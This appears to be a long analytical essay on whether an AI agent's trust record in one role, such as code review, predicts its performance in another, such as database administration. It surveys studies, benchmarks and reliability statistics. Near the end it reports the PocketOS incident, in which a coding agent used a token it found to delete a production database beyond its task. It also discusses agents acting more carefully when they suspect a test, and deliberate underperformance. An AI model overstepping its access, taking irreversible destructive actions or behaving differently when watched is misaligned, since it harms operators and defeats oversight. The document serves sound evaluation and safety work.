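*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (2024) casts doubt on whether people transfer trust in a regular way. In its three studies, a robot's performance in one environment had no systematic effect on what people expected of it in another, even when the robot had been faulty, because their judgements varied too much. In the earlier experiment, the robot stayed in the same setting, and participants had just sorted the tasks into categories, which may have drawn their attention to similarity. The company's decision is closer to the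 2024 studies, because an agent that moves from reviewing to the database changes both its tasks and its surroundings.

### Judging ability and intention separately

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) tested whether people carry over their view of a robot's skill separately from their view of what it is trying to do. In an online game, 400 participants watched a drone search for targets in varying weather. They then decided whether to let it map terrain or fight fires, or to give up points to take control. Mapping needed the same skill as searching but involved different priorities. Fire-fighting needed a different skill but posed the same choice between a safe option and a risky one.

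Half the participants believed their partner was a robot. Their ratings of its capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifted by 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. Their ratings of its appetite for risk shifted by 0.22 and 0.16 respectively. So capability ratings carried over better to mapping and risk ratings to fire-fighting, the tasks where each was relevant, although the differences are small. Both judgements also affected whether people handed over control. Appetite for risk is much narrower than conduct, but the result suggests that delegators can judge competence and conduct separately when an agent changes roles.

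Participants were worse at recognising a weak drone that avoided risks. It chose the easier location, so it succeeded more often than a weak drone that took risks. Among participants who thought a human was controlling it, 52.5 percent judged it highly capable but cautious, and only 25 percent described it correctly. Among those who thought it was a robot, 22.5 percent made the same mistake and 52.5 percent described it correctly. A delegator could similarly overestimate the ability of an agent that turns down difficult jobs.

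### Why a more capable model can do worse in use

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so people have to use the few answers they have seen to guess where it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this process the *human generalization function*. They collected 18,972 examples of it, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

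For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their beliefs at all, so the researchers focused on pairs likely to change someone's mind. BERT, a small language model, learned to predict fairly well when people would revise their beliefs. It predicted a change in 46 percent of cases after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one, so people seem to learn more from failures.

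Vafa and colleagues then considered how these beliefs affect a model's performance in use. If $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of work that people give to model $f$ in the form of question $x$, and $t(x)$ is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{performance in use}=\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x)$$

A better model has more questions with $t(x)=1$, but its good answers also change $h$. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user reasonably assumes that the second model can do all mathematics. If the work divides equally among the three subjects, the second model gets a third of it wrong, even though it can do everything the first can.

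To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched the answers of eight models. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. It gives more weight to wrong answers when a user demands more confidence before relying on the model. Here are three of the eight:

| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
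| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca (a small model) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a great deal. The reversal is small, and it relies on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, since nobody in the study deployed a model. A more reliable result is that all the scores in the last column are poor. Nearly all the weight there falls on wrong answers, so a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means people would have had a little over 60 percent confidence, on average, in answers that were wrong.

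These models date from around 2023, and current ones get far more of the questions right. But the mechanism applies to any model whose successes hide its weaknesses, however good it is overall. Nobody would have proposed Agent A for the database if it had got only 60 percent of its code reviews right. It was considered because it got 95 percent right, and in the new role an unnoticed weakness could destroy data.

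*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) suggests why people miss such weaknesses. It found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation is a fair starting point, since benchmark scores correlate strongly across models, but a delegator should drop it when the agent's own results contradict it.

People also seem to assume that tasks that are hard for them are hard for AI. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study that found this in laboratory experiments. Participants concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks that people find easy and its successes on tasks that people find hard. Someone reasoning this way would expect an agent that finds a subtle security hole to be able to run a backup.

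### How people react to errors

A more recent experiment measured how people act on such judgements when money is involved. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool made one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

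Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI by more, so they may affect what people say about a tool more than whether they use it. The errors also followed a plain pattern, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange failures if they can predict them.

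The bids also seem to respond surprisingly little to the tool's record. If the tool had kept its demonstrated success rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, yet the bids fell by only about 6 cents instead of 20. Part of the gap may arise because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and success also depended on how well they wrote them. Even so, a delegator who reacts this weakly would see little difference between an agent that gets 95 percent of its reviews right and one that gets 85 percent.

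### When one system's failure lowers trust in another

Distrust can also spread from one AI system to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found in 13 studies with 3,724 participants that people generalise an algorithm's failure more broadly than a person's. In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose hours of home care had been cut sharply. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated the same for another person. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

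The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology. It also appeared when the task changed from Britain's Universal Credit payments to American Social Security. These comparisons can't rule out that people simply expect more mistakes from algorithms, because everyone had read about a failure. In a further study, the researchers told all participants that 35 to 40 percent of such calculations were inaccurate, and the gap remained. Participants also thought that algorithms resembled one another more than people do, and this belief statistically accounted for the gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers told participants that the systems had little in common.

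Longoni and colleagues think there is little basis for generalising from one agency's AI system to another's, because agencies build their systems separately or buy them from different suppliers. Generalising from one AI agent to another is sometimes correct, since both may use the same faulty model. But if Agents A and B run on unrelated models, a failure by Agent A is much weaker evidence about Agent B, and rejecting Agent B because of it could leave the company with a worse administrator.

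### AI systems as judges of other agents

AI delegators could in principle avoid these habits by reading every entry in a record and calculating from it. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested whether models let a label override the record. They first asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, and all eight rated the humans higher on average. They then showed the models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on which would do better next time. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Most models favoured the algorithm, and some usually chose it even when it had the worse record.

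When the researchers repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5, the models chose the better predictor more reliably, and their bets showed only a slight preference for algorithms. Their stated trust had become roughly neutral, with some lean toward algorithms. The bias has largely faded, but it changed direction within two years, which is a reason to test an AI delegator's choices each time its model changes. The models' stated trust would have been a poor guide to their choices.

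A model can also ignore a track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), Zhou, Song and colleagues gave small models a question, two other agents' answers to it, and those agents' answers to five earlier questions. One agent had always been right on the earlier questions and the other always wrong. After training the models to answer correctly, the researchers swapped the two agents' reliability for the final question only. A model that relied on the track records would trust the wrong agent, and its accuracy would collapse. In the versions where the agents also showed their reasoning, accuracy changed little. One model's accuracy went from 86.5 to 81.1 percent in mathematics and from 86.5 to 89.2 percent in coding. The models were judging the current answers and had learned little from the track records.

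Their solution separates the two judgements. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each agent's reliability. It then receives the profile with the new question and answers, but not the history. When the researchers also rewarded a small model for naming the reliable agent, it reached 100 percent in both subjects. Larger models could use the method without extra training, and it helped most when several agents gave convincing but false arguments.

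A model that uses a reputation can also be misled by it. With the new method, a swap like the earlier one cut the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by more than 40 percent. An agent that behaves well until it has earned enough trust poses the same risk. Zhou and colleagues drew the history and the new question from the same dataset, so they tested whether models use a record, but not whether models stop using it when it is no longer relevant.

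### AI delegators and a change of task

Chu and Huang come closer to testing this. They found that models can notice evidence about a partner and still choose badly. Their main benchmark has 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about relying on a partner. The rules and costs are fully specified, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9 percent of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3 percent and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5 percent.

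In one scenario, the partner does a small job of type X, a job of type Y and then a large job of type X. It has a 70 percent chance of being good at each type, independently of the other. A good partner succeeds 90 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent. After the first job, a software change has a 40 percent chance of resetting the partner's skill at X to a coin toss. The delegator can pay 3.5 for a backup on the final job, or go without one and lose 12 if the partner fails.

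If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70 to 87.5 percent, and the possible software change then lowers it to 72.5 percent. The partner would succeed at the final job with probability 0.735, so delegating has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is lower than the loss from using the backup. If the first job fails, delegating has an expected loss of 5.88, which is higher than the loss from using the backup. The result of job Y should make no difference in either case.

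Chu and Huang gave models two versions of this history that differed only in whether job Y had succeeded. This was one of five pairs in which the right choice was the same for both versions. Five of the seven models handled all five pairs correctly, and the other two handled four. Models can therefore ignore a result from an unrelated task, at least when they are told in the instructions that the tasks are independent.

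The models had more trouble deciding when to gather more evidence. In 32 scenarios where testing the partner cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Across all the models, more than half of these unnecessary tests could not have lowered later costs even if the tests had been free. Sonnet also tended to overlook what it could learn from ordinary work. In seven scenarios, the best first step was to assign a job in a way that revealed how well the partner did it, but Sonnet always took the option that was cheaper at the time. In seven matching scenarios where it could buy the same information as an audit, it always did. As the company's delegator, Sonnet might pay for another inspection of Agent A's code reviews and pass up a cheap database job from which it would learn more.

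The benchmark also gives its models a statement of how skill at one task relates to skill at the other, which the company lacks. A harder test would omit that statement and compare a model's predictions, based on agents' records in one role, with the agents' actual results in a second role. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Chu and Huang ran such a test, so there is still little evidence on whether an AI delegator would give Agent A's 200 reviews too much or too little weight.

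## What a trust record for one role must contain

Agent B's database record so far consists of two numbers, four successes and five jobs. It doesn't show what the jobs were, what the agent had the power to change, or how bad its failure was. Nobody can measure transfer between two roles by comparing records that leave these things out. A fuller record might look like this, with invented details:

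| Date (2026) | Job | Difficulty | Access | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Suggest a faster version of a slow report | Routine | Read live data | Program timed both versions | Success |
| 21 October | Add an index to speed up order searches | Routine | Change the live database | Program timed searches before and after | Success |
| 3 November | Restore a table from a backup | Routine | Write to a copy | Program compared every row | Success |
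| 12 November | Add a column to the customer table | Hard | Change the live database | Engineer read the log | Failure: no orders for 11 minutes, no data lost |
| 20 November | Remove the accounts of former staff | Routine | Manage live accounts | Engineer checked the staff list | Success |

Agent B ran on the same model version throughout, but its operator rewrote its instructions on 10 November. An engineer chose the jobs and kept two large migrations for a human. The logs contain no command outside the agent's permissions.

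The success rate is still 80 percent, but it looks less impressive. All four successes were routine jobs, and the agent failed the only hard one. Only two of the five jobs came after the change of instructions.

### The error that each field prevents

A trust record must include the kind and difficulty of each job, or a delegator can mistake easy work for skill. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave review agents code changes that contained a human-confirmed bug and counted how often an agent identified it in its top five comments. The agents performed as much as 25.5 percent worse on one large company's private code than on public projects. A reader could see the bug in the changed lines themselves in 46.1 percent of the public cases but only 22.8 percent of the private ones, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop.

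Where many agents have attempted the same tasks, difficulty can be a number. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, place models, harnesses and coding tasks on one scale. If $m$ is the model's ability, $h$ the harness's contribution and $d$ the task's difficulty, then

$$\text{chance of success}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+h-d)}}$$

An agent that gets 95 percent of its jobs right has a total ability about 2.9 units above their difficulty. If the next jobs are 2 units harder, its expected success rate falls to 72 percent, even though the agent hasn't changed.

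The access field shows which mistakes an agent had the chance to make. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave six small open models ordinary database tasks with hidden hazards, including an administrator's password in an application table. Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20. Granite-4.1-8B never saw the password, so it had no chance to use it. A record should therefore note when an agent encountered a hazard, even if nothing went wrong.

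The record needs two entries for severity, one for what the agent did and one for what data was permanently lost. In the same study, none of 432 trials on the database system Cassandra ended in permanent loss of protected data, compared with 15 percent on MySQL and SQLite. By default, Cassandra takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table. The researchers had also cleared a MySQL log that might have been used to restore some of the data. An agent that deletes a table on Cassandra has been as careless as one that does so on SQLite, but a record that listed only "no data lost" would hide that carelessness.

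The company should fill in these entries from the command log. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20 percent of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

The method of checking matters because two reasonable checks can give opposite impressions. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of a reviewer's comments were useful and what share of known defects it found. Of the comments made by Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78 percent were useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the defects.

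The record must also allow outcomes to be corrected later, as the integrity field in AgentReputation does. About half the bugs that Yang and colleagues identified were found only after the project had accepted the faulty code. Some of Agent A's 190 reviews recorded as correct could likewise have approved code with faults that nobody has found yet.

The date and configuration show what a score should be compared with. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, detection rose from 47.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9 percent with Claude Opus 5 in about five months, so a score of 60 percent went from strong to mediocre. The harness also affects scores. On *DiagDBench*, a benchmark of database repair, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 56.2 out of 100 in a simple harness and 52.4 in OpenAI's Codex.

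The record should also state who assigned each job and why, because an engineer who withholds dangerous work from any agent raises that agent's success rate.

### Reliability beyond the success rate

Agent B did each job once, so its record can't show whether it would succeed again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures for what an average leaves out, in four groups:

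- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or a data format changes.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

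If $p_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the consistency of its outcomes is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

If an agent always succeeds at four kinds of job and always fails at a fifth, its success rate is 80 percent and its consistency is 1, so the company can keep it away from the fifth kind. An agent that succeeds at every kind of job 80 percent of the time has the same average but a consistency of only 0.36, and the company can't tell in advance which jobs will fail. High consistency doesn't by itself mean an agent is good, since one that always fails also scores 1.

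Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1 percent of jobs would look acceptable on average. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of a research benchmark and a customer-service benchmark. Reliability improved much less than accuracy. The newest models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success better, but outcomes still varied between runs, and many models remained sensitive to rewording.

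Other work supports the concern about repeated runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. Stronger models may avoid much of this inconsistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested the model Luna and the stronger Sol three times each on finding the causes of system faults. The share of cases solved in some runs but not all was 32–36 percent for Luna and 7–8 percent for Sol. So the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found may not hold for every kind of work.

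The company could rerun each of Agent B's five jobs five times on a copy of the database. The 25 results would be weaker evidence than 25 different jobs would give, because they would reveal little about how the agent would handle a sixth kind of job. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between attempts, between tasks and between scenarios for this reason.

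### Describing two roles in the same terms

To compare roles, someone has to describe both with the same headings. Skills, tools and ways of failing are a reasonable start:

| | Code review | Database administration | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Reading unfamiliar code, predicting what a change will do | Finding causes in logs and measurements, ordering steps on a busy system | Predicting the effect of a database command |
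| Tools | Code search, sometimes tests | Database console, monitoring, backups | Small |
| Ways of failing | Missing faults outside the changed lines, raising false alarms | Treating symptoms, interrupting other users' work | Accepting the nearest explanation |

Review agents mostly read. Even Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer in the study by Yang and colleagues, ran code in only 9.7 percent of its turns. Agent A's record is therefore probably weak evidence about how it runs commands.

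The shared way of failing is more promising. Review agents struggled with bugs they could confirm only by looking beyond the changed lines, and some trusted misleading comments in the code. In one DiagDBench case, the agent kept closing connections that were slowing the database but never traced what kept opening new ones. Both failures could come from settling for the nearest explanation. If they do, Agent A's results on faults outside the changed lines would predict its database work better than its overall 95 percent. This is a guess, but the company could test it if the record listed where each fault was.

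A common list of faults would also help. DiagDBench uses 17 root causes drawn from administrators' manuals, such as poor index design, competing locks and full disks. A marketplace could label code reviews with the same causes, although a reviewer can show from code alone only that it recognises a poor index, not that it can deal with a full disk. *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (2026) divides the life of a database into design, implementation, operation, debugging and maintenance, and these stages could be used to record the mix of work.

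The description of each job should also name the database system, because two models can rank differently on different systems. In DiagDBench, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash beat Kimi K3 on PostgreSQL by 42.3 to 39.4 but lost to it on MySQL by 44.0 to 46.0, though both gaps are small.

### What current benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks for code review mostly measure whether an agent finds known faults. The best systems found 71.9 percent of them in the study by Yang and colleagues and about 33 percent in the one by Pereira and colleagues, who used older models and different code. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), agents raised about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. These results differ so much that calling an agent "good at code review" means little without naming the test.

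Every change in the first two benchmarks contains a known fault, so neither measures how often an agent wrongly sends back sound code, which Agent A's record does count. Most review benchmarks also stop after one round, while real reviewers read the corrected version too. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests several rounds, and the best model scored slightly above 0.55 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms.

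Database benchmarks are closer to the job, since the agent works on a running system. In DiagDBench, the agent gets a complaint and a faulty database, and has to repair the fault and explain it. But safe operation makes up 10 percent of the mark for the explanation, which is 30 percent of the total, so safety directly determines only 3 percent of the score. The benchmark also leaves out creating databases, adding capacity and migrating data. The best score, 56, is low partly because the researchers picked test cases that an older agent had handled badly.

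*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives safety more weight. Across 848 automated runs on 106 scenarios, agents achieved the required result in 19.6 percent of runs but did so safely in only 12.4 percent, so a benchmark that ignored safety would have overstated their success by more than half. The best automated system had a safe success rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for the human reference, though newer models would probably do better.

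The company can't tell from these scores whether good reviewers make good administrators, because none of the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested as reviewers is among the five in DiagDBench.

### Testing whether one record predicts another

A transfer study would need agents that have worked in both roles. For each agent in turn, the researchers hide its database results and predict them from its reviews, using a rule they fitted to the other agents. They then compare this prediction with the simplest alternative, which gives every new agent the other agents' average database success rate. If $y_i$ is agent $i$'s actual rate, $\hat y_i$ the prediction from its reviews and $\bar y_{-i}$ the average of the others, then

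$$\text{improvement}=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y_{-i})^2}$$

A result of 0 means the reviews added nothing, and a negative result means they made the predictions worse. A transfer study should fix its thresholds for success before the analysis, as Zhu did in a similar out-of-sample comparison between benchmarks. Ge and colleagues likewise compared their predictions for new agents with each task's average success rate, and found that their predictions were more accurate.

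In a large sample, the improvement is roughly the square of the correlation between the two roles, so a correlation of 0.79 removes about 62 percent of the squared error. But if that correlation comes from only 14 agents, its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 0.93, and the reduction could be anywhere from 20 to 86 percent. If database success rates vary between agents with a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error left after using the reviews could be anywhere from about 7 to 18 points. The company's choice between Agents A and B depended on whether the typical gap between roles was above or below about 11 points, so a study of this size might not help it decide.

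The interval also assumes that the agents are independent. Xia and Wang had 14 agents, but these combined just four base models with four harnesses. If agents on the same model were exactly alike, the sample would really contain four agents. If half the variation between agents came from the base model, a standard rough correction would count the 14 as about six. The number of independent agents makes a large difference:

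| Independent agents | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.79 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.71 to 0.995 |
| 6 | −0.06 to 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.73 to 0.84 |

Researchers can reduce this problem by hiding agents that share a base model as a group, so that the rule is never fitted to agents closely related to those it is tested on.

Short records cause the opposite error, because chance makes real transfer look weaker than it is. If true success rates vary by 10 points between agents and each agent has 200 reviews but only five database jobs, a true correlation of 0.79 would be measured as about 0.37. With 64 database jobs per agent, it would be measured as about 0.68. Fifty agents with 64 jobs each would need 3,200 database jobs. That is feasible on copies, since Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials in their main set, but independent agents are harder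 to find than jobs.

The jobs should also be varied. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. For database work, this favours a mix of jobs involving backups, slow queries and access changes over 64 jobs that all involve slow queries.

Transfer between two roles needs to be tested in each direction. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a judge model to compare transcripts from one field and predict ability in another. Transcripts of agents doing coding and cybersecurity work predicted ability in each other's field with squared errors of about 0.35 and 0.33, against baselines of 2.14 and 1.39. They also helped to predict performance in fields where models only answer questions, but transcripts from those fields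 didn't help to predict performance in agent work. Reviewing is closer to answering a question than database work is, so a good database administrator's record might predict its reviewing better than Agent A's reviews predict its database work. The result is also a reason to keep full transcripts as well as verdicts.

### Which agents get into the study

Agents that have worked in both roles are rarely a random sample. Suppose half of all good reviewers would succeed at 90 percent of database jobs and the other half at 50 percent. If operators test their agents privately and offer only the better half for database work, researchers who study agents with both kinds of experience will find that good reviewers succeed 90 percent of the time. The average for all good reviewers is 70 percent, which is the better forecast for one that hasn't been tested on database work, such as Agent A.

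Missing results can have a similar effect in benchmark data. Zhu limits his conclusions to models that someone chose to run on the economic benchmarks.

The way operators choose systems for a new role can also hide how well performance in the old role predicts performance in the new one. Operators may move a mediocre reviewer to database work only when it has some other strength, just as firms may have promoted weak salespeople only when they had other strengths.

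Random assignment solves both problems. A marketplace could give a fraction of its trial jobs to agents chosen at random from all its reviewers, using copies of databases. Where that costs too much, the record should at least include the reason for each assignment, so that researchers can compare agents that got their jobs in the same way.

### When no program can check the result

Xia and Wang limit their method to work that a program can check. That excludes much of code review, because someone has to decide whether a comment was worth making. Pereira and colleagues asked three expert developers to label 60 review comments, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Three AI judges largely agreed on which reviewers were better but not on how good they were. For all nine systems, GPT-5.4 rated comments as useful most often and DeepSeek V4 Flash least often.

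Agent A's success rate as a reviewer is 95 percent and Agent B's is 85 percent, but the judges could account for part of that gap if a lenient one had marked A's reviews and a strict one B's. The record should therefore name the judge, and a transfer study should use the same judge for every agent within a role. But if the study uses one AI judge for both roles and that judge favours confident explanations, confident agents will score well as both reviewers and administrators, and part of the measured transfer will come from the judge's bias.

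Program checks also have gaps. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. DiagDBench checks a repair by rerunning the user's queries and timing them. In the case of the reopened connections, a human administrator pointed out that closing active sessions could disrupt other people's work, a problem that timing the queries would not detect. For jobs with such side effects, the company could have an expert examine a random sample of the logs, including those of successful jobs.

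### When the agent suspects a test

A study that uses trial jobs in both roles measures how well behaviour in one test predicts behaviour in another. If an agent is more careful whenever it suspects a test, it will look good in both roles, and the study will find strong transfer that may not hold on a live database. Measurements of competence are less prone to this error, though a model that deliberately underperforms in tests would distort them too.

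Each entry should therefore state whether the job was real or a trial. If an agent has done both, researchers can compare its conduct on similar jobs, and a clear difference would be a reason to discount the trials. Researchers can also hide hazards in routine work, as Kaya and colleagues did. Their models found the planted password only while doing other tasks, never in the one task designed around it.

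Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested gives a further check. A remark shows that the agent considered the possibility, but finding none doesn't rule it out, because an agent may suspect a test without writing that down.

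## From a record to permission: stakes, sample size and staged access

Even if the company knew that Agent A would get 95 percent of database jobs right, the same rate it achieves as a reviewer, that might not be good enough, because a failed database job does far more harm than a failed review.

Let $g$ be what the company gains when an agent does a job correctly, $L$ what it loses when the agent fails, and $p$ the chance of success. Delegating is better than leaving the job undone when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

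$$p\,g>(1-p)\,L\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{L+g}$$

If a failed review costs four times the gain, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 percent. Agent A's reviewing score of 0.946 is well above that, and Agent B's 0.839 is slightly above it. If a failed database job destroys the database, and that loss is 999 times the gain, the threshold is 99.9 percent. An agent that succeeded 95 percent of the time would cost the company an average of about 49 times $g$ per job.

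Most database failures are milder than that, so the company should count disasters separately from ordinary failures. Agent B's one failure, for example, stopped orders for 11 minutes and lost no data. Suppose an agent gets 80 percent of jobs right and its ordinary failures cost $2g$ each. It earns an average of $0.4g$ per job before any disasters, enough to cover the loss of one database about every 2,500 jobs. An administrator with an 80 percent success rate could therefore be worth having, while one with a 99 percent success rate could ruin the company if its rare failures were all disasters.

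The threshold also depends on what happens if nobody does the job. If the disk is filling up and inaction would cost $10g$, the threshold falls from 99.9 to 98.9 percent. A company that would go bankrupt without its data should demand more than 99.9 percent, because the first disaster would put it out of business before it could benefit from a good average over thousands of jobs.

### What a clean record can prove

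An agent that has never destroyed a database may still do so one day. If its true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ jobs in a row without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the underlying bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

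Suppose, generously, that all 200 of Agent A's reviews had been flawless. The bound on its failure rate in database work would then depend on the borrowing weight:

| Borrowing weight | Database jobs the reviews count as | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | None |

Even with full transfer, the bound is 15 times the 0.1 percent that the company can accept. In a role with stakes this high, the record can't show that the failure rate is acceptable, whichever view of transfer is right. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 flawless jobs, or nearly 60 years at Agent B's pace of roughly one job a week. Its operator would have replaced the model many times by then.

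A single failure considerably increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying software that learns by trial and error, reports that showing a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The company's stricter standard would take about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300 trials, respectively.

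A delegator could accept less than 95 percent confidence and go by the expected value alone. The beta formula gives a score of 0.999 after 998 flawless jobs, which is about a third as many as 95 percent confidence requires but still far more than either agent has on record. Some roles require a much longer record. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, sets a target of roughly one damaging run in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 flawless runs to demonstrate. It reports that no current system is close to meeting this target.

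Employers don't ask a human administrator for 3,000 flawless jobs, though, because they can rely on what they know about administrators in general, who very rarely destroy a database. A marketplace could supply similar evidence about agents by pooling records. If a hundred companies each gave 30 jobs to the same configuration, the pool would reach 3,000 jobs within months. But the jobs would have to be varied, since a hundred companies with similar databases might all fail to trigger the same fault.

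### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on 25 April 2026, founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database the day before. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes.

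When the agent's credentials didn't work, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, a digital key that authorises commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

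Crane first reported that the newest usable backup was three months old. Railway later restored the data, according to Crane and Railway's chief executive, both quoted in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). By then, rental firms had spent a Saturday receiving customers whose bookings they couldn't see.

Role-specific trust would probably not have prevented this. PocketOS had given a coding agent a coding task, which even a strict system of separate records would have allowed. The agent took on the role of database administrator on its own, by using a key it found.

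A record could have helped if it had shown what the agent did when a task got stuck and a powerful credential was within reach. Routine jobs seldom create that situation, so a test has to create it on purpose. In an illustrative case from Kaur, a test provokes the failure in 90 percent of attempts if the system is unsafe and 10 percent if it is safe. One clean result then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. It would take about 4,400 clean routine trials to get as much evidence about whether a failure rate is 0.1 or 0.05 percent. The company could plant a production token on a copy of its systems and block Agent A's normal route, although an agent that suspected a test might leave the token alone.

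A token that could change only web addresses would have made the deletion command fail, even if nobody knew anything about the agent. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit tokens like this. Abdelwahab partly disagrees in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says the company offered tokens limited to a workspace or a project, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Neither account describes a token limited to web addresses, so the available options might have reduced the damage without preventing a deletion inside the permitted project.

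A delay would also have helped. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

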